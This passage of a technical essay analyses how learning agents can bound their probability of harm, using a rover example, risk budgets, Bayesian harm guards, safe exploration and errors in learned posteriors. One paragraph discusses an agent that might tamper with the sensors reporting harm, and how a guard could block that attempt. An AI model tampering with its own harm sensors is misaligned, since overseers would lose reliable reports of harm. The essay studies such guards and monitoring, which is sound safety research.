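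The remedy is to set one harm limit $\Delta$ for the whole task and divide it among the plans. If plan $j$ has a limit of $\alpha_j$ and these limits add up to at most $\Delta$, the union bound keeps the total probability of harm at or below $\Delta$, however many plans there are. *Risk-Bounded Dynamic Scheduling of Temporal Plans* takes a related approach to schedules whose tasks have uncertain durations, allocating risk under one limit on the probability of failure. Enwerem and colleagues suggest tightening the safety level as the number of plans grows.

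An equal split is the easiest to implement, but it makes the agent extremely cautious. A total of 0.05 over 1,000 plans, or 50 seconds of motion for the simulated robot, leaves 0.00005 for each. A planner that estimates this risk by sampling would need about 20,000 samples to expect even one in the worst fraction it is supposed to examine. If the number of plans is unknown, the designer can use shrinking limits such as

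$$\alpha_j=\frac{\Delta}{j(j+1)},$$

which add up to $\Delta$ over an endless task. The first plan gets half the budget, and the hundredth gets about a ten-thousandth of it.

An equal split can also waste the budget. Suppose the rover has read "firm" and wants to cross three times within a total limit of 0.01. Each crossing gets 0.0033, but the first has a risk of 0.0034, so the rover can't begin. Yet all three together have a risk of only 0.0089. The rover does better if it charges each crossing for the risk it actually involves. By the execution-risk recursion, an agent that has a budget of $\Delta$ and survives an action with risk $r$ has

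$$\Delta'=\frac{\Delta-r}{1-r}$$

left for the future.

| Crossing after a "firm" reading | Budget beforehand | Risk of this crossing | Budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0034 | 0.0066 |
| 2 | 0.0066 | 0.0029 | 0.0037 |
| 3 | 0.0037 | 0.0026 | 0.0011 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.0023 | over budget |

The rover has to stop after three crossings, even though the fourth would be safer than any of the first three. If each crossing had its own limit of 0.01, the rover would never have to stop, and even on firm soil it would have a 63 percent chance of getting stranded within a thousand crossings.

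More probing could allow more crossings within the risk limit, but no more than ten. The rover still gets stuck on firm soil once in a thousand crossings, and learning can't remove that risk, so ten crossings would reach the limit even if the soil were certain to be firm. To allow more, the designer would have to raise the limit or build a rover that is less likely to get stuck on firm ground.

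## Whether a bound on average risk holds in the actual environment

Each risk in the rover's budget is averaged over two kinds of soil, but the slope has only one of them. The plan to cross only after a "firm" reading has an average probability of harm of 0.0028, well below the limit of 0.01. But if the slope is loose, the probe still reads "firm" one time in ten, and the crossing then strands the rover one time in five, so the probability of harm is 0.02, twice the limit.

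How much this matters depends on where the prior came from. An operator with a thousand rovers, on slopes of which a tenth really are loose, can rely on the prior-average guarantee because it describes losses across the whole fleet. For a single rover on a kind of slope nobody has surveyed, the prior of 0.1 is an opinion, and there is no fleet over which good and bad cases can average out. Its operator would want a true-parameter guarantee, which holds whatever the soil is.

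A limit on the average does say something about individual environments. Let $\rho(\theta)$ be the probability that a plan leads to harm if the unknown parameter is $\theta$, and let $\bar\rho$ be its average over the prior. Suppose that environments with a combined prior probability of $m$ each have a risk of at least $k\bar\rho$. They alone contribute at least $mk\bar\rho$ to the average, so $mk\bar\rho\le\bar\rho$ and

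$$m\ \le\ \frac{1}{k}.$$

By Markov's inequality, environments with at least ten times the average risk can make up at most a tenth of the prior. If the average risk is limited to 0.01, harm can still be certain in environments that make up 1 percent of the prior, as in the earlier choice between left and right.

For a single environment $\theta$, the same argument gives $\rho(\theta)\le\Delta/b_0(\theta)$. A designer who wants a risk of at most 0.01 even on loose soil, which has a prior probability of 0.1, can therefore set the average limit to 0.001. The designer can also write a separate constraint for each kind of soil. The table compares some plans, assuming that the probe's errors are independent from one reading to the next.

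| Plan | Harm if firm | Harm if loose | Average harm | Average chance of crossing safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross after one "firm" reading | 0.0009 | 0.020 | 0.0028 | 0.817 |
| Cross after half of such readings | 0.0005 | 0.010 | 0.0014 | 0.409 |
| Cross only after two "firm" readings in a row | 0.0008 | 0.002 | 0.0009 | 0.729 |

Using a second probe to protect the rover on loose soil sacrifices much less than using a coin toss. But a limit on average risk only guarantees that the risk in the actual environment is at most that limit divided by the environment's prior probability, so the limit must be very strict when there are many possible environments. With a hundred equally likely environments, the average limit would have to be 0.0001 to guarantee a risk of at most 0.01 in each.

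### The most cautious plausible hypothesis

An agent can do better by using its observations to decide which environments it still has to guard against. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guard that blocks any action an AI system proposes if the estimated probability of harm is too high. They picture a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well, one of whom is right. The majority can outvote that member if the committee averages its estimates, but the highest estimate is always at least as high as the right one. Real theories are not equally credible, so the hard part is deciding which ones to leave out.

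They begin with observations that are independent draws from one fixed distribution, like repeated probes of the same slope. Suppose that the agent has a finite or countable list of hypotheses, that no two of them predict the same distribution of observations, and that the true one, $\theta^*$, has a positive prior probability. By a theorem that Doob published in 1949, the posterior probability of $\theta^*$ then tends to 1, with probability 1. Let $\rho(\theta)$ now be the probability that the proposed action causes harm if $\theta$ is true, and define the cautious hypothesis as

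$$\tilde\theta=\arg\max_\theta\; b_t(\theta)\,\rho(\theta).$$

From some time onward, $\rho(\theta^*)\le\rho(\tilde\theta)$. The proof needs only that $\theta^*$ has become the most probable hypothesis, because then

$$b_t(\theta^*)\,\rho(\tilde\theta)\ \ge\ b_t(\tilde\theta)\,\rho(\tilde\theta)\ \ge\ b_t(\theta^*)\,\rho(\theta^*),$$

and dividing by $b_t(\theta^*)$ gives the result.

The agent can't tell from the theorem when that time has come. On a loose slope, the probe reads "firm" twice in a row one time in a hundred. The product of posterior and risk is then about 0.0003 for loose soil and 0.001 for firm soil, so the cautious hypothesis is that the soil is firm. The guard therefore estimates a risk of 0.001 when the true risk is 0.2. Further probing would eventually correct the mistake, but the rover may already have crossed by then. Independence is also a poor assumption for a learning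 agent, because its past observations affect its actions and therefore what it observes next.

For that case, Bengio and colleagues use an argument that holds from the first step. It concerns the reciprocal of the posterior probability of the truth, $W_t=1/b_t(\theta^*)$. If the observations really come from $\theta^*$, the average value of $W$ after one more observation $o$ is

$$\sum_o P(o\mid\theta^*)\,\frac{\sum_\theta b_t(\theta)P(o\mid\theta)}{b_t(\theta^*)\,P(o\mid\theta^*)}\ \le\ \frac{1}{b_t(\theta^*)}\sum_\theta b_t(\theta)\sum_o P(o\mid\theta)\ =\ W_t.$$

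The factor $P(o\mid\theta^*)$ cancels, and the remaining probabilities add up to 1. A process like this, which never rises on average, is called a supermartingale. For example, suppose $W$ starts at 10 for a rover on loose soil. A "loose" reading (probability 0.9) lowers $W$ to 2, and a "firm" reading (probability 0.1) raises it to 82, so its average after one reading is $0.9\times 2+0.1\times 82=10$.

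A positive supermartingale has at most a $1/m$ chance of ever reaching $m$ times its starting value, a result known as Ville's inequality. Bengio and colleagues explain it with a share price that never rises on average. If the price had more than a one in twenty chance of multiplying by twenty, an investor could buy the share, wait for that to happen, and make a profit on average. Applied to $W$, the inequality says that

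$$\Pr\nolimits_{\theta^*}\big(b_t(\theta^*)\ge\phi\,b_0(\theta^*)\ \text{for every } t\big)\ \ge\ 1-\phi.$$

If the failure allowance $\phi$ is 0.05, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the true hypothesis's posterior probability never falls below a twentieth of its prior probability. Bengio and colleagues also construct a case that comes arbitrarily close to this bound, so the bound can't be improved in general.

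The guard can use this to decide which hypotheses to drop. It ranks them from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least $\kappa$ times the combined posterior of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The combined posterior never exceeds 1. So if $\kappa<\phi\,b_0(\theta^*)$, the true hypothesis stays in this plausible set at every step with probability at least $1-\phi$. As long as it does,

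$$\rho_t(\theta^*)\ \le\ \max_{\theta\ \text{plausible at}\ t}\ \rho_t(\theta)$$

for every action the agent might propose. The guard blocks an action if the right-hand side is above $\Delta$.

A bound that doesn't use the plausible set is much weaker. It equals the largest value of $b_t(\theta)\rho_t(\theta)$ divided by $\phi\,b_0(\theta^*)$. For the rover, with $\phi=0.05$ and $b_0(\theta^*)=0.1$, the bound never falls below about 0.2, however many "firm" readings the rover gets, so the guard would never let the rover cross.

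### The guarded rover

The designer doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so $\kappa$ must be set low enough for the least probable one. With a failure allowance of 5 percent and a smallest prior probability of 0.1, $\kappa$ must be just under 0.005. After one "firm" reading, loose soil has a posterior probability of 0.012 and stays in the plausible set, so the guard estimates the risk of crossing at 0.2 and blocks it. After a second "firm" reading, the probability falls to 0.0014 and loose soil is removed from the set. The estimated risk is then 0.001, and the rover may cross. If the readings are mixed, the rover may cross once "firm" readings outnumber "loose" ones by two.

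Suppose the rover keeps probing until the guard lets it cross. On a loose slope, the "firm" readings ever get two ahead of the "loose" ones with probability $(1/9)^2=1/81$, so the rover gets stranded with probability $0.2/81\approx 0.0025$. On a firm slope, the guard always lets it cross eventually, after 2.5 probes on average, and the risk is 0.001. Both risks are below 0.01, so this rover is safe enough on either soil. On loose soil, however, it would usually probe forever, so the designer has to decide when it should stop.

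The 5 percent and the 1 percent in this example measure different things. The failure allowance $\phi$ limits the probability that the true hypothesis ever leaves the plausible set, over the agent's whole life. The harm limit $\Delta$ is the most risk that the guard accepts in a single action while the true hypothesis is still in the set. Once it has left, the guard may approve an action that is certain to cause harm. For $n$ approved actions, the general bound on the probability of harm is therefore

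$$\phi+n\Delta,$$

which is 0.06 for a single crossing. The rover does much better than this because even loose soil strands it only one time in five and the probe is fairly accurate. A designer who needs a proven total of 0.01 for one crossing could set both $\phi$ and $\Delta$ to 0.005. Then $\kappa$ falls below 0.0005, and "firm" has to get three readings ahead.

### The price in caution

Because $\kappa$ has to be low enough for the least probable hypothesis, adding one unlikely hypothesis makes the guard slower to drop all the others. If the designer adds a third kind of soil with a prior probability of 0.0001, $\kappa$ falls to 0.000005. "Firm" readings must now outnumber "loose" ones by five before the guard drops loose soil, even if the new kind of soil is harmless. Giving each hypothesis its own threshold, $\phi$ times its prior probability, avoids this problem, and Ville's inequality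 would justify that too. With infinitely many hypotheses, however, separate thresholds could leave an infinite plausible set to check, whereas a single $\kappa$ always leaves a finite one.

Probing can't rule out a hypothesis that predicts the same readings as the truth. Suppose one hypothesis is that the soil gives the same readings as firm ground but collapses when a rover crosses it. Probing never changes its probability relative to the hypothesis that the soil is firm, so if it starts in the plausible set, the guard may forbid crossing forever. Bengio and colleagues treat excessive caution as an open problem, since some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. In their simulation, a guard with a small $\kappa$ rejected almost every action. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, an idea they take from Cohen and Hutter.

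Keeping untested hypotheses can also help. Bengio and colleagues consider an agent that might tamper with the sensors that report harm. One hypothesis is that the reports show whether harm has occurred, and another is that they show only what the sensors recorded. The two make identical predictions until the sensors first fail. If $\kappa$ is small enough, both are very likely to remain plausible until then. So if the first hypothesis counts tampering as harm, the guard can block the first attempt to tamper.

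*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* gets a similar effect from an average. Its agent's beliefs allow rewards as low as $-L$, although the real ones lie between 0 and 1. A hypothesis with probability $p$ that predicts a permanent reward of $-L$ lowers the value of an otherwise perfect plan from 1 to $1-p(L+1)$. A mentor takes over when even the best plan is worth $-1$ or less. With $L=999$, a 0.2 percent probability of this disaster is enough to trigger the handover, so the size of the imagined loss serves the same purpose as $\kappa$ in the guard.

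A guard can also use the posterior average directly. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training an AI system to approximate the Bayesian posterior over statements about the world and using its predictions to block harmful actions. They state their safety result relative to that posterior, which they distinguish from the unknown true distribution. They acknowledge that the posterior can be wrong if there are too few data or the prior is bad, and their argument does not cover honest mistakes from lack of data. On a loose slope that has just given a "firm" reading, a perfectly honest predictor would put the risk of crossing at 0.0034, and a guard with a limit of 0.01 would approve the crossing.

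### Smoothness in place of prior mass

The theorem about cautious hypotheses applies to a list of possibilities that each have a positive prior probability. When the unknown is the height of the ground at every point of a landscape, the possibilities can't be listed this way. A continuous prior gives any exact landscape a probability of zero, so $\phi\,b_0(\theta^*)$ is also zero and no positive $\kappa$ is small enough for the theorem to apply.

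Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, obtain a true-parameter guarantee for such problems by assuming that safety changes gradually from state to state. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, is given the exact state that each action leads to. Each state $s$ also has an unknown safety value $q(s)$, which must stay above a threshold $q_{\min}$ and which the agent can measure with some noise. The agent starts in a small set of states that the designer knows to be safe.

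SafeMDP models $q$ with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite number of points have a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel determines how strongly the values at two points are correlated. After $t$ measurements, the process gives every state a mean $\mu_t(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t(s)$, including states the agent has never visited. The algorithm forms the interval

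$$\mu_t(s)\pm\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_t(s)$$

and intersects it with the earlier intervals for the same state, so that the lower end $l_t(s)$ never falls. It then repeats three steps.

1. It certifies a state $s$ if some state $s'$ already in the safe set satisfies $l_t(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge q_{\min}$, where $d$ is distance and $L$ is the fastest rate at which $q$ can change.
2. Of the certified states, it adds to the safe set those that the agent can reach in one step from the previous safe set and from which it can get back there through certified states.
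3. It goes to the most uncertain state in the safe set whose measurement might lead to further certification, measures $q$ there, and updates the intervals.

If the lower bound at one state is 0.3 above the threshold and $q$ changes by at most 0.1 per metre, the algorithm can certify states up to 3 metres away. If a measurement near the edge of that region raises the lower bound there to 0.2 above the threshold, the algorithm can also certify states within 2 metres of the measured point. The second step keeps the agent out of places like Moldovan and Abbeel's ski valley.

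Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\phi$, the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually finds all the states it could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. In this setting, every state is either safe or unsafe once $q$ is fixed, so the failure allowance $\phi$ is also the harm limit, bounding the probability of ever entering an unsafe state.

The guarantee holds for every function that meets their regularity assumption, however unlikely it is under the Gaussian process. The assumption is that $q$ changes no faster than $L$ and that its norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions associated with the kernel, is bounded, which limits how rough $q$ can be. The designer has to supply both bounds. If $q$ in the example could change by 0.2 per metre, a state 3 metres away might be 0.3 below the threshold even though the algorithm had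 certified it. A thin crust or a hidden cliff edge breaks the assumption altogether. Turchetta and colleagues regard some assumption of this kind as unavoidable.

The width of the intervals that the theorem requires is

$$\beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\,\ln^3(t/\phi),$$

where $B$ bounds the square of the norm and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements could provide about $q$. Even if $\gamma_t$ were only 1, then after 525 measurements with $\phi=0.05$ the intervals would extend almost 490 standard deviations in each direction. Turchetta and colleagues instead used $\beta_t=2$, or about 1.4 standard deviations, when they simulated a rover on a height map of Mars. If the Gaussian process is accurate, that leaves about an 8 percent chance that the true value at a given state is below the interval. They say that this choice aims at safety in each iteration separately, not over the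 whole run.

With this setting, the simulated rover explored more than 80 percent of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations and attempted no unsafe action. A version that ignored the need to return got stuck early. One that ignored the safety threshold tried to cross the edge of a crater, and random exploration also ended in an unsafe action. These results show that both conditions in the second step matter, but the theorem does not cover the intervals used in the experiment.

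A recent successor, described in Murali, Deka and Baumann's *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), uses neither a Gaussian process nor the bound on the norm. It estimates $q$ at each state from a weighted average of measurements within a distance $\lambda$. The method also needs a safe starting set and known dynamics, but the only regularity it requires is a known $L$. A measurement taken up to $\lambda$ away may differ from the value at the state by $L\lambda$, so the uncertainty never shrinks below that, however much data the agent collects. With $L=0.1$ per metre and $\lambda=2$ metres, that is 0.2. Processing a new measurement takes constant time, whereas with a Gaussian process the time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali and colleagues report that, in tests that included real Martian terrain data, their algorithm found nearly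 three times as many safe states as a method based on Gaussian processes, without a violation.

### When the prior is wrong

The cautious-hypothesis theorem requires the true hypothesis to have nonzero prior probability. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* gives an example in which it has none. An agent believes that a coin is biased towards either heads or tails, by the same amount in each case, but the coin is fair. The logarithm of the posterior odds follows a random walk, so the agent becomes almost certain of one bias, then of the other, and never settles on either.

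A rover can make the same mistake. Suppose it is on a third kind of soil, which the designer left out, and the probe reads "firm" and "loose" equally often there. The lead of "firm" over "loose" is a symmetric random walk, which reaches two with probability 1. A rover that keeps probing until the guard lets it cross will therefore cross eventually with probability 1, even if rovers always sink in this soil. The 5 percent failure allowance does not protect the rover, because it applies only to the soils the designer listed.

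*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* points out that if the data are independent and none of the hypotheses is true, the posterior concentrates on those whose predictions are closest to the true distribution. Closeness here refers to predicting the observations, so the hypothesis that best predicts the probe's readings may be badly wrong about what happens during a crossing.

A planner underestimates risk when its prior gives the truth too little probability. If the prior probability of loose soil is 0.001 instead of 0.1, the planner calculates the risk of crossing at once as 0.0012 and sends the rover up immediately. The guard does better if $\kappa$ is just under $0.05\times 0.001$, because loose soil then starts in the plausible set and "firm" readings must still outnumber "loose" ones by two before the rover crosses. But if the designer keeps the old value of 0.005, the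 guard excludes loose soil before the first reading.

A low prior probability on the true environment would matter less over a long life without irreversible harm. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, the bound on regret depends on the true environment's weight $w$ only through $\ln(1/w)$, so dividing $w$ by ten adds only about 2.3 to that term. Theorists call the assumption that $w$ is positive a "grain of truth". In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) object that this assumption guarantees little on short tasks, which may end before the agent can correct its prior.

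They measure how wrong the prior is by its total variation distance $\varepsilon_0$ from the true prior, the distribution from which the environment really comes. Their theorem covers algorithms whose action probabilities change by at most $n$ times any change in the posterior. Thompson sampling, which draws one environment from the posterior and takes the best action for it, has $n=1$. If the actions' average rewards differ by at most $B$, where $B$ is now a range of rewards, using the wrong prior changes the expected total reward over $T$ steps by at most

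$$2nT^2\varepsilon_0B.$$

Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which the loss is about a quarter of this, so in the worst case the loss grows as $T^2$.

Their proof first shows that the probability of any event over a whole run, including harm, differs by at most $2nT\varepsilon_0$ between the wrong prior and the right one. For Thompson sampling over ten steps with $\varepsilon_0=0.001$ and $B=1$, the loss of reward is at most 0.2 out of a possible 10, but the probability of harm can rise by as much as 0.02. The bound allows the same increase however small the original probability is, so an error that hardly affects reward can triple the probability of a rare harm, from 0.01 to 0.03.

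A planner with a strict harm limit may not meet the theorem's conditions. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of a rule that always takes a certain action if the prior gives it any probability of being the best, so a tiny change in the prior reverses the choice. The rover's limit has the same effect. Crossing without a probe is acceptable if the probability of loose soil is 0.0452 but forbidden if it is 0.0453, and no fixed $n$ covers a jump like that.

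A simpler bound does apply to such a planner. If a plan's average harm is at most $\Delta$ under the planner's prior, it is at most $\Delta+\varepsilon_0$ under the true prior. In the worst case, a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the probability moves from environments where the plan is harmless to environments where it is fatal. This bound doesn't grow with the number of steps, because it compares the plan's true average harm with the harm the planner calculated, not with what a better-informed agent would have done. But if the limit is 0.01 and the prior may be off by 0.05, the true average harm could be as high as 0.06. Both bounds apply to averages over the true prior, so neither limits the risk on the particular slope where the rover is.

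Designers can estimate a prior from earlier tasks of the same kind. In the cases that Simchowitz and colleagues analyse, the number of tasks needed to reduce the error to $\varepsilon_0$ grows as $1/\varepsilon_0^2$. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore takes ten thousand times as many tasks, and someone must be willing to let an agent explore each one.

Deep learning researchers often choose a prior for convenience. *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) examines Bayesian deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action and the agent holds a posterior over the network's weights. The usual prior for the weights is normal. In networks trained on 18 benchmark tasks, however, the weights took extreme values more often than a normal distribution predicts, and a Laplace distribution fitted them much better. The usual model of the prediction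 errors also failed statistical tests. This problem is worse, because a wrong error model can leave the agent confident in the wrong range of values even with unlimited data.

They also found that agents earned more reward with an artificially sharpened posterior, which should not happen if the prior and the error model are right. A designer who tunes an agent for reward would therefore be tempted to sharpen it. One of the milder settings they tried squares the posterior probabilities and rescales them. For the rover, this would cut the posterior probability of loose soil after a "firm" reading from 1 in 82 to 1 in 6,562.

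## How errors in the belief change the bound on harm

A rover that squares its posterior in this way misjudges the slope, but its true risk is still well defined. The rover computes the approximate belief from its past actions and observations and uses that belief to choose its next action, so the procedure is still a policy.

The error affects the risk estimate that the planner compares with the limit. Suppose the rover reads "firm", squares its posterior once, and then plans as many crossings as a total risk limit of 0.01 allows. It plans nine crossings, whereas the exact posterior would allow only three. It estimates the total risk of the nine at 0.009, but their true risk is 0.019.

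### Two bounds for a fixed plan

Consider one plan, including its responses to every possible observation, and let $\rho(\theta)$ be the probability that it leads to harm if the unknown parameter is $\theta$. Write $b$ for the exact posterior and $\hat b$ for the approximate belief. The planner's estimate and the true risk are

$$\hat r=\sum_\theta \hat b(\theta)\,\rho(\theta),\qquad r=\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\rho(\theta).$$

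Let $\rho_{\min}$ and $\rho_{\max}$ be the lowest and highest values of $\rho(\theta)$. Both beliefs add up to 1, so subtracting $\rho_{\min}$ from every $\rho(\theta)$ leaves the difference between the two risks unchanged:

$$r-\hat r=\sum_\theta\big(b(\theta)-\hat b(\theta)\big)\big(\rho(\theta)-\rho_{\min}\big)\ \le\ \varepsilon\,(\rho_{\max}-\rho_{\min})\ \le\ \varepsilon.$$

The positive differences $b(\theta)-\hat b(\theta)$ add up to the belief error $\varepsilon$, and the negative ones can only lower the sum, so the true risk is at most the estimated risk plus $\varepsilon$. The same additive bound applies to a wrong prior.

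The multiplicative bound uses ratios instead. If the exact posterior never gives any hypothesis more than $K$ times the probability that the approximate belief gives it, then

$$r=\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\rho(\theta)\ \le\ K\sum_\theta \hat b(\theta)\,\rho(\theta)=K\hat r.$$

The rover may cross when it estimates the risk at 0.01 or less, which means it assigns loose soil a probability of at most about 0.045. With a belief error of 0.05, the exact probability could be 0.095 and the true risk of crossing would be 0.02, twice the limit. The increase is no larger because loose soil strands the rover only one time in five. A designer who knew nothing about $\rho$ would have to allow for a risk of 0.06, as with a wrong prior. The ratio $K$ is 2.1 here, so the multiplicative bound is 0.021.

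For rare harm, the additive bound is much weaker, because the belief error does not shrink along with the risk.

| Planner's estimate | Additive bound, $\varepsilon=0.005$ | Multiplicative bound, $K=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0051 | 0.0002 |

To keep the true risk below $\Delta$, a designer can give the planner a stricter limit of $\Delta-\varepsilon$ or $\Delta/K$. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\Delta$, the first limit is negative and rules out every plan. The second is always positive, but with $K=3$ it would fall to 0.0033 for the rover, which could then no longer cross after a single "firm" reading because that carries a risk of 0.0034.

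The difference grows when the agent plans many times. Suppose the designer divides a total limit of 0.05 among a thousand plans. Belief errors of 0.001 per plan add up to 1, so the additive bound is useless. If $K$ is 2 for every plan, the total is at most 0.1.

The multiplicative bound can be far higher than the true risk. For the rover with the squared posterior, $K$ is 80, because squaring makes loose soil 80 times less likely. Multiplying the estimate of 0.009 by 80 gives 0.73, while the true risk is 0.019. The bound is so high because most of the estimated risk came from firm soil, whose probability was about right. If the approximate belief gives some possible hypothesis a probability of zero, $K$ is infinite.

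### What training controls

Designers can rarely measure $\varepsilon$ or $K$, since both depend on the exact posterior. What they have is a training objective. In variational inference, the designer chooses a family of simple distributions and searches it for the one closest to the posterior. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) notes that this method measures closeness by the "reverse" Kullback–Leibler divergence,

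$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat b\,\|\,b)=\sum_\theta \hat b(\theta)\,\ln\frac{\hat b(\theta)}{b(\theta)}.$$

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. A hypothesis with $\hat b(\theta)=0$ adds nothing to the sum. If the approximation drops a hypothesis of probability $m$ and scales up the others so that they sum to 1, the divergence is only $-\ln(1-m)$, which is about 0.02 nats for a hazardous hypothesis with a probability of 0.02. If that hypothesis makes harm certain, the true risk is at least 0.02, but the planner's estimate leaves out this 0.02 entirely.

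An optimiser can often lower the divergence by dropping such a hypothesis. Suppose the posterior has a large peak and a small one, and the family contains only single bell curves. A curve wide enough to cover both peaks puts a lot of its probability in the gap between them, where the exact posterior has almost none, so the divergence is very large. A curve that covers only the large peak has a very small divergence.

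A small enough divergence does limit the belief error. Pinsker's inequality states that

$$\varepsilon\ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat b\,\|\,b)},$$

so a designer who wants to certify an error of at most 0.005 needs a divergence of at most $2\times 0.005^2=0.00005$ nats. Dropping the hypothesis above costs about 400 times as much. The inequality is also pessimistic. An approximation that drops a hypothesis of probability 0.005 has a belief error of exactly 0.005, but its divergence is about 0.005 nats, a hundred times too large for the certificate. In practice the designer may not know the divergence at all, because the training loss differs from it by a constant that depends on the intractable part of the posterior.

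The opposite divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\hat b)$, is infinite if the approximation $\hat b$ gives zero probability to a hypothesis that is possible under $b$. Amortised inference minimises something closer to this divergence. The designer draws many parameters from the prior, simulates data for each, and trains a neural network to turn data into a posterior. Training takes a lot of computation, but the trained network needs only a moment for each new data set, which suits an agent that has to update its belief at every step. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) gives the objective as the average of a "strictly proper" score over simulated parameters and data. Such a score is best on average only when the network outputs the exact posterior, so perfect training would give exact beliefs.

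Imperfect training can leave large errors in the network's response to rare warnings. With the logarithmic score, the network's shortfall is $\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\hat b)$ averaged over all simulated data sets. Suppose a warning appears in one data set out of 10,000 and should raise the probability of a hazard to 0.5, but the network outputs 0.001. The divergence on that data set is 2.8 nats, but it adds less than 0.0003 nats to the average. A training run of a few thousand simulations would probably never include the warning.

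The choice of distribution family also matters. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) trains a network to estimate a quantity from two data sets that may not match, and the network outputs a normal distribution. This may be accurate enough for a posterior with one peak, but it can understate the risk when there are two. For example, if 95 percent of the exact posterior lies around 0 and 5 percent around 10, each part with a standard deviation of 1, the normal distribution with the best average logarithmic score has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2.4. If values above 8 are dangerous, this distribution gives a probability of danger of 0.0009, while the exact probability is 0.049. According to the paper, the approximation holds only for the kinds of data that the training simulator can produce, so an agent that meets something new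 has no assurance that it is accurate.

Mixing a share $\eta$ of the prior back into the belief can restore dropped hypotheses. The estimate becomes $(1-\eta)\hat r+\eta r_0$, where $r_0$ is the plan's average risk under the prior. Suppose the rover has read "firm" and its approximate belief has dropped the loose-soil hypothesis. The estimated risk of crossing is then 0.001, but with $\eta=0.1$ it rises to 0.0030, close to the true 0.0034. After a "loose" reading, the mixture also gives 0.0030, far below the true risk of 0.1005, because the prior does not take the reading into account.

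### How accurate learned posteriors are

Recent tests have compared learned posteriors with exact ones for variable selection and classification, but not for rare harm. *SelectPFN* (2026) uses a prior-data fitted network, which is trained on data sets simulated from a prior and takes a whole data set as input. For each variable in a regression problem, it estimates the probability that the variable belongs in the model. On problems small enough to enumerate the exact posterior, its average error was 0.047 after 25,000 training steps, 0.037 after 100,000, and 0.028 for a larger network.

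More training and larger networks help. But because the belief error is the largest error over all events, it must have averaged at least 0.028 even for the best network, which is nearly three times the rover's harm limit. This matters little for variable selection. *SelectPFN* reports that the remaining wrong choices have minor consequences, and many of them are near-ties. But in a decision about harm, the same error could make a true risk of 0.038 look like 0.01.

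Errors can also be concentrated in a few inputs, which an average doesn't show. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) finds that the error comes from a small number of inputs near the boundary where the predicted class changes. With 4,096 data points, a fifth of the inputs accounted for 80 percent of the divergence from the reference posterior. The reference was itself a sampled approximation, and its samples also disagreed most near the boundary, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how wrong the network was on each input. Overall, though, the network's error was several times the reference's.

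The network was also well calibrated overall, meaning that events it gave a probability of, say, 30 percent happened about 30 percent of the time. Checking its overall calibration therefore did not reveal the concentrated errors. These were worst for large data sets, which were rare in training. A learning agent's data set grows for as long as it operates, so a long-lived agent could reach the sizes where the errors are worst.

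A designer can sometimes correct a learned posterior by importance sampling, which means drawing samples from the network's approximate posterior and weighting each one by the ratio of the exact posterior to the approximation. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) did this for data from individual participants, using a separate statistical program to compute the exact posterior up to a constant. The weighting corrected a slight bias for one participant. For two data sets, the learned posterior was too far from the exact one for the correction to work, and a diagnostic based on the largest weights detected the problem.

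Such a diagnostic is useful but can only examine the samples the network produces. If the network has dropped a hypothesis of probability 0.02 and is otherwise accurate, every sample gets the same weight of 0.98, so the diagnostic detects no error.

### Beliefs made of samples

A particle belief is a set of samples, so it can take any shape, unlike a belief restricted to a family of simple curves. However, a small set can miss an unlikely hypothesis by chance. With 16 independent samples, the probability of missing a hypothesis of probability 0.05 is $0.95^{16}\approx 0.44$.

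| Probability of the hypothesis | Chance that 16 samples miss it | Samples needed to include it with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 0.98 | 4,603 |

Enwerem and colleagues use 16 particles in their simulated box-stowing task. At a safety level of 0.95, their controller averages the worst 5 percent of outcomes. That is less than one particle out of 16, so the controller rounds up and uses only the worst particle. If 5 percent of the possible slot positions would cause a collision and none of the 16 particles is among them, the controller's risk estimate includes no collisions.

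For a particle belief over a continuous parameter, neither bound from the start of this section is useful. The exact posterior assigns probability 0 to the finite set of sampled points, while the particle belief assigns it probability 1, so the belief error is 1 for any number of particles. A guarantee must instead apply to the average of a particular function, such as the risk of a particular plan.

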